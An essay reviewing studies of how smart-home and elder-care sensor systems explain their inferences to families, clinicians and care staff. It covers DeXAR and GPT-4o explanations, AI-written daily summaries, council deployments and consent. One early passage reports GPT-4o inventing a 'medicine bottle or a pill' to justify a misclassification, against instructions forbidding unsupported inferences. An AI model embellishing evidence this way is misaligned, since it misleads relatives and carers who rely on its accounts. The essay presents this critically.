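Language models can make explanations of the same sensor evidence more convincing. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Explainable Activity Recognition in Smart Homes*, Fiori, Civitarese and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o DeXAR's conclusions and the sensor events behind them, and asked it to explain them to non-experts. In surveys of 247 people recruited online, participants rated these explanations higher than DeXAR's own sentences. Only 4 per cent of participants were over 50, and the surveys included only correct conclusions.

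The researchers also looked at explanations of wrong conclusions. In one case, someone was watching television but DeXAR classified the activity as taking medicines. DeXAR's own explanation cited repeated hand gestures and the person's presence in the dining room. GPT-4o added that the person was probably handling "a medicine bottle or a pill", although no sensor had detected either and its instructions prohibited inferences that the data didn't directly support.

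A daughter who read GPT-4o's version might decide not to phone her father to remind him about his tablets. DeXAR's version is clumsier but easier to doubt, because hand gestures in a dining room are obviously weak evidence of taking medicine. Newer models may follow the instruction better, but the task still encourages embellishment because the model is given a conclusion and a few events and has to connect them.

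Fiori and colleagues trace many of the mistakes to moments when people were switching activities. The system had no label for these transitions and had to choose an activity from its list, much as a goal recogniser has to choose a destination when the true one is not on its list.

DeXAR's accuracy also varied widely between activities. On a scale where 1 means that a system finds every instance without false alarms, it scored 0.43 for taking medicines and 0.90 for leaving home on one set of recordings. The score for leaving home is encouraging, but it measures how well DeXAR recognizes a departure as it happens, not how well it warns of one beforehand.

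The same research group has tried replacing human raters with language models. Fiori and colleagues report that the method in *Using Large Language Models to Compare Explainable Models* (2024) gives results very close to those of a survey. This could save time and money, but a model that reproduces people's ratings may also reproduce their preference for persuasive wording.

*X-BCD* (Civitarese and Bettini, 2026) comes closer to clinical practice. It presents a system that detects changes in the routines of people with mild cognitive impairment and describes those changes to clinicians in plain language. In a preliminary evaluation on data from real patients, an expert assessment supported the claim that the descriptions were interpretable. This does not show whether they would improve clinicians' decisions.

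### What older people and relatives want to know

People who wear a monitor can compare its output with how they feel. *Wearing Trust* (2026) reports interviews with 31 people in China, aged 61 to 76, about how they decide when to rely on health wearables. The title attributes their judgements to "bodily experience and everyday use". All had used a device for at least four months, so the sample probably underrepresents people who lost trust early and gave up. The researchers did not check whether the devices were accurate, so they can't say whether people trusted the accurate ones.

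For *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, Li, Chan and colleagues (2026) showed AI-written summaries of an older person's day to 12 relatives of older people in the United States. Most wanted as much detail as possible, and they looked for reasons when something seemed odd. One asked about a lost Wi-Fi connection, "Is it, like, Grandma's fault or the device's fault?" They also expected to interpret the data themselves, using what they knew about their relative's habits.

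The researchers interviewed only two older people at this stage, and both said they would be happy to share such summaries. Li and colleagues suspected people couldn't judge this from samples, so they installed 33 sensors in the flat of a healthy 81-year-old woman and gave her a smartwatch. For three months, a language model wrote a daily summary for her and her son. She had about an hour to read each summary before he received it, and could remove any sentence or stop it from being sent. If she did nothing, it was sent to her son.

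She had also said beforehand that she was comfortable sharing everything. Once the summaries began, she worried about how they made her look. One described her as having "remained mostly sedentary" and listed her movements around the kitchen. Each statement matched the sensor data, but she felt the summary portrayed her as someone who never went out, even though she walked her dog every day. Most of the sensors were inside the flat, so they recorded her time indoors in much more detail than her time outside.

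An explanation of an inferred goal can mislead in the same way, by accurately describing what the sensors detected but leaving out whatever happened where there were no sensors. The woman could see the problem because she knew how she had spent the day, but her son couldn't.

The mother seldom used her control over the content, removing ten sentences on three of the 90 days when a summary arrived. She and her son both read the summaries on at least 90 per cent of days and asked to keep receiving them after the study. Li and colleagues chose a family with few care needs and no serious conflict, and checked most of the summaries before the family saw them. The study shows that worries can arise even in easy conditions, but not how common they are. A person with dementia might be unable to review a summary within an hour, and the system would then send every summary by default.

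### Home sensors in three English councils

Researchers from the University of Oxford and RAND Europe studied home sensors in three English councils between August 2024 and April 2025. For *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care* (2025), they interviewed 51 staff and other professionals, 16 relatives or other unpaid carers, and only three people who used the service. So few users took part mainly because many lacked the capacity to consent to an interview. Care staff also suggested whom to interview, which may have favoured people who were satisfied with the sensors.

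Interviewees thought the sensors made people safer and more independent, reassured families and helped staff assess needs more objectively. The researchers found limited evidence of these effects and could not obtain the data for an economic analysis. At one council, 18 people completed a first questionnaire and 12 completed a second, but the answers were too incomplete and inconsistent to support conclusions.

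The councils, whose names are the researchers' pseudonyms, sent the information to different people. In Riverbourne, a specialist team reviewed the data from about 100 homes and contacted families when something needed attention. In Eastvale, with more than 600 users, the technology company handled urgent alerts, while families watched for gradual changes themselves. In Steelgate's long-term pilot, the home care provider and council staff shared the work.

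This affects what an explanation has to contain. If each home produced one false alert a month, Riverbourne's team would see about three a day and could learn which kinds to doubt, but it would need the explanation to describe the person's habits, such as a regular visitor on Thursdays. An Eastvale family would know the person much better. However, it would see only one false alert a month and have nothing to compare it with, so it would need to be told how often similar alerts turn out to be false.

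The study also shows how a service can fail to collect the information its inferences depend on. Riverbourne first planned to monitor people for six weeks after they left hospital. Referrals and installations came late, so the sensors often missed the period needed to establish a baseline, and the council shifted towards assessments and long-term monitoring. An explanation that someone is "less active than usual" may therefore rest on a poor record of their usual activity. Laboratory experiments would not reveal this problem because they supply the data ready-made.

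### The person under observation

In all of these services, the person whose behaviour the system interprets may not see its reasons. Bromley Council says that service users must give written consent after learning about its Lilli sensors, and that care agency staff can then run reports to help detect "aberrant behaviour". A service user who consents knows that a system will watch for changes, but her consent doesn't ensure that she will be told if, months later, it classes her new habit of getting up at five as a warning sign.

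A resident needs to know who receives the information and how to correct it, and she may need to hear this in a single sentence from someone she trusts. Staff and relatives need more detail because they have to decide what to do. But if only they get an explanation, they may decide what her behaviour means without asking her.

In the COACH trial, substitute decision makers consented on behalf of the participants, who then showed what they thought of the prompts by ignoring them or answering back. *Home Health System Deployment Experience for Geriatric Care Remote Monitoring* (2026) describes a similar case, in which researchers tested a system of ten sensors with someone who had cognitive impairment. The person's adult son installed and set up the system, with advice from a language model on where to put the sensors. To judge whether the person tolerated the sensors, the researchers checked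 whether anyone had tampered with them or turned them off.

One sensor, in plain sight on a counter, showed signs of tampering. The researchers suggest putting it somewhere less visible next time. That may protect the data, but the person could have moved the sensor because they objected to it.

In their review of earlier work, the council researchers also found little evidence on how people respond to the information on monitoring dashboards. The studies described here don't show whether giving reasons for alerts helps care staff dismiss false ones without ignoring real ones. A team like Riverbourne's could test this by showing reasons with a random half of its alerts, then recording what staff did and what the family or a visit revealed. If residents can't complete an interview or questionnaire, researchers could observe their reactions, as the COACH team did, and count refusal as an answer.
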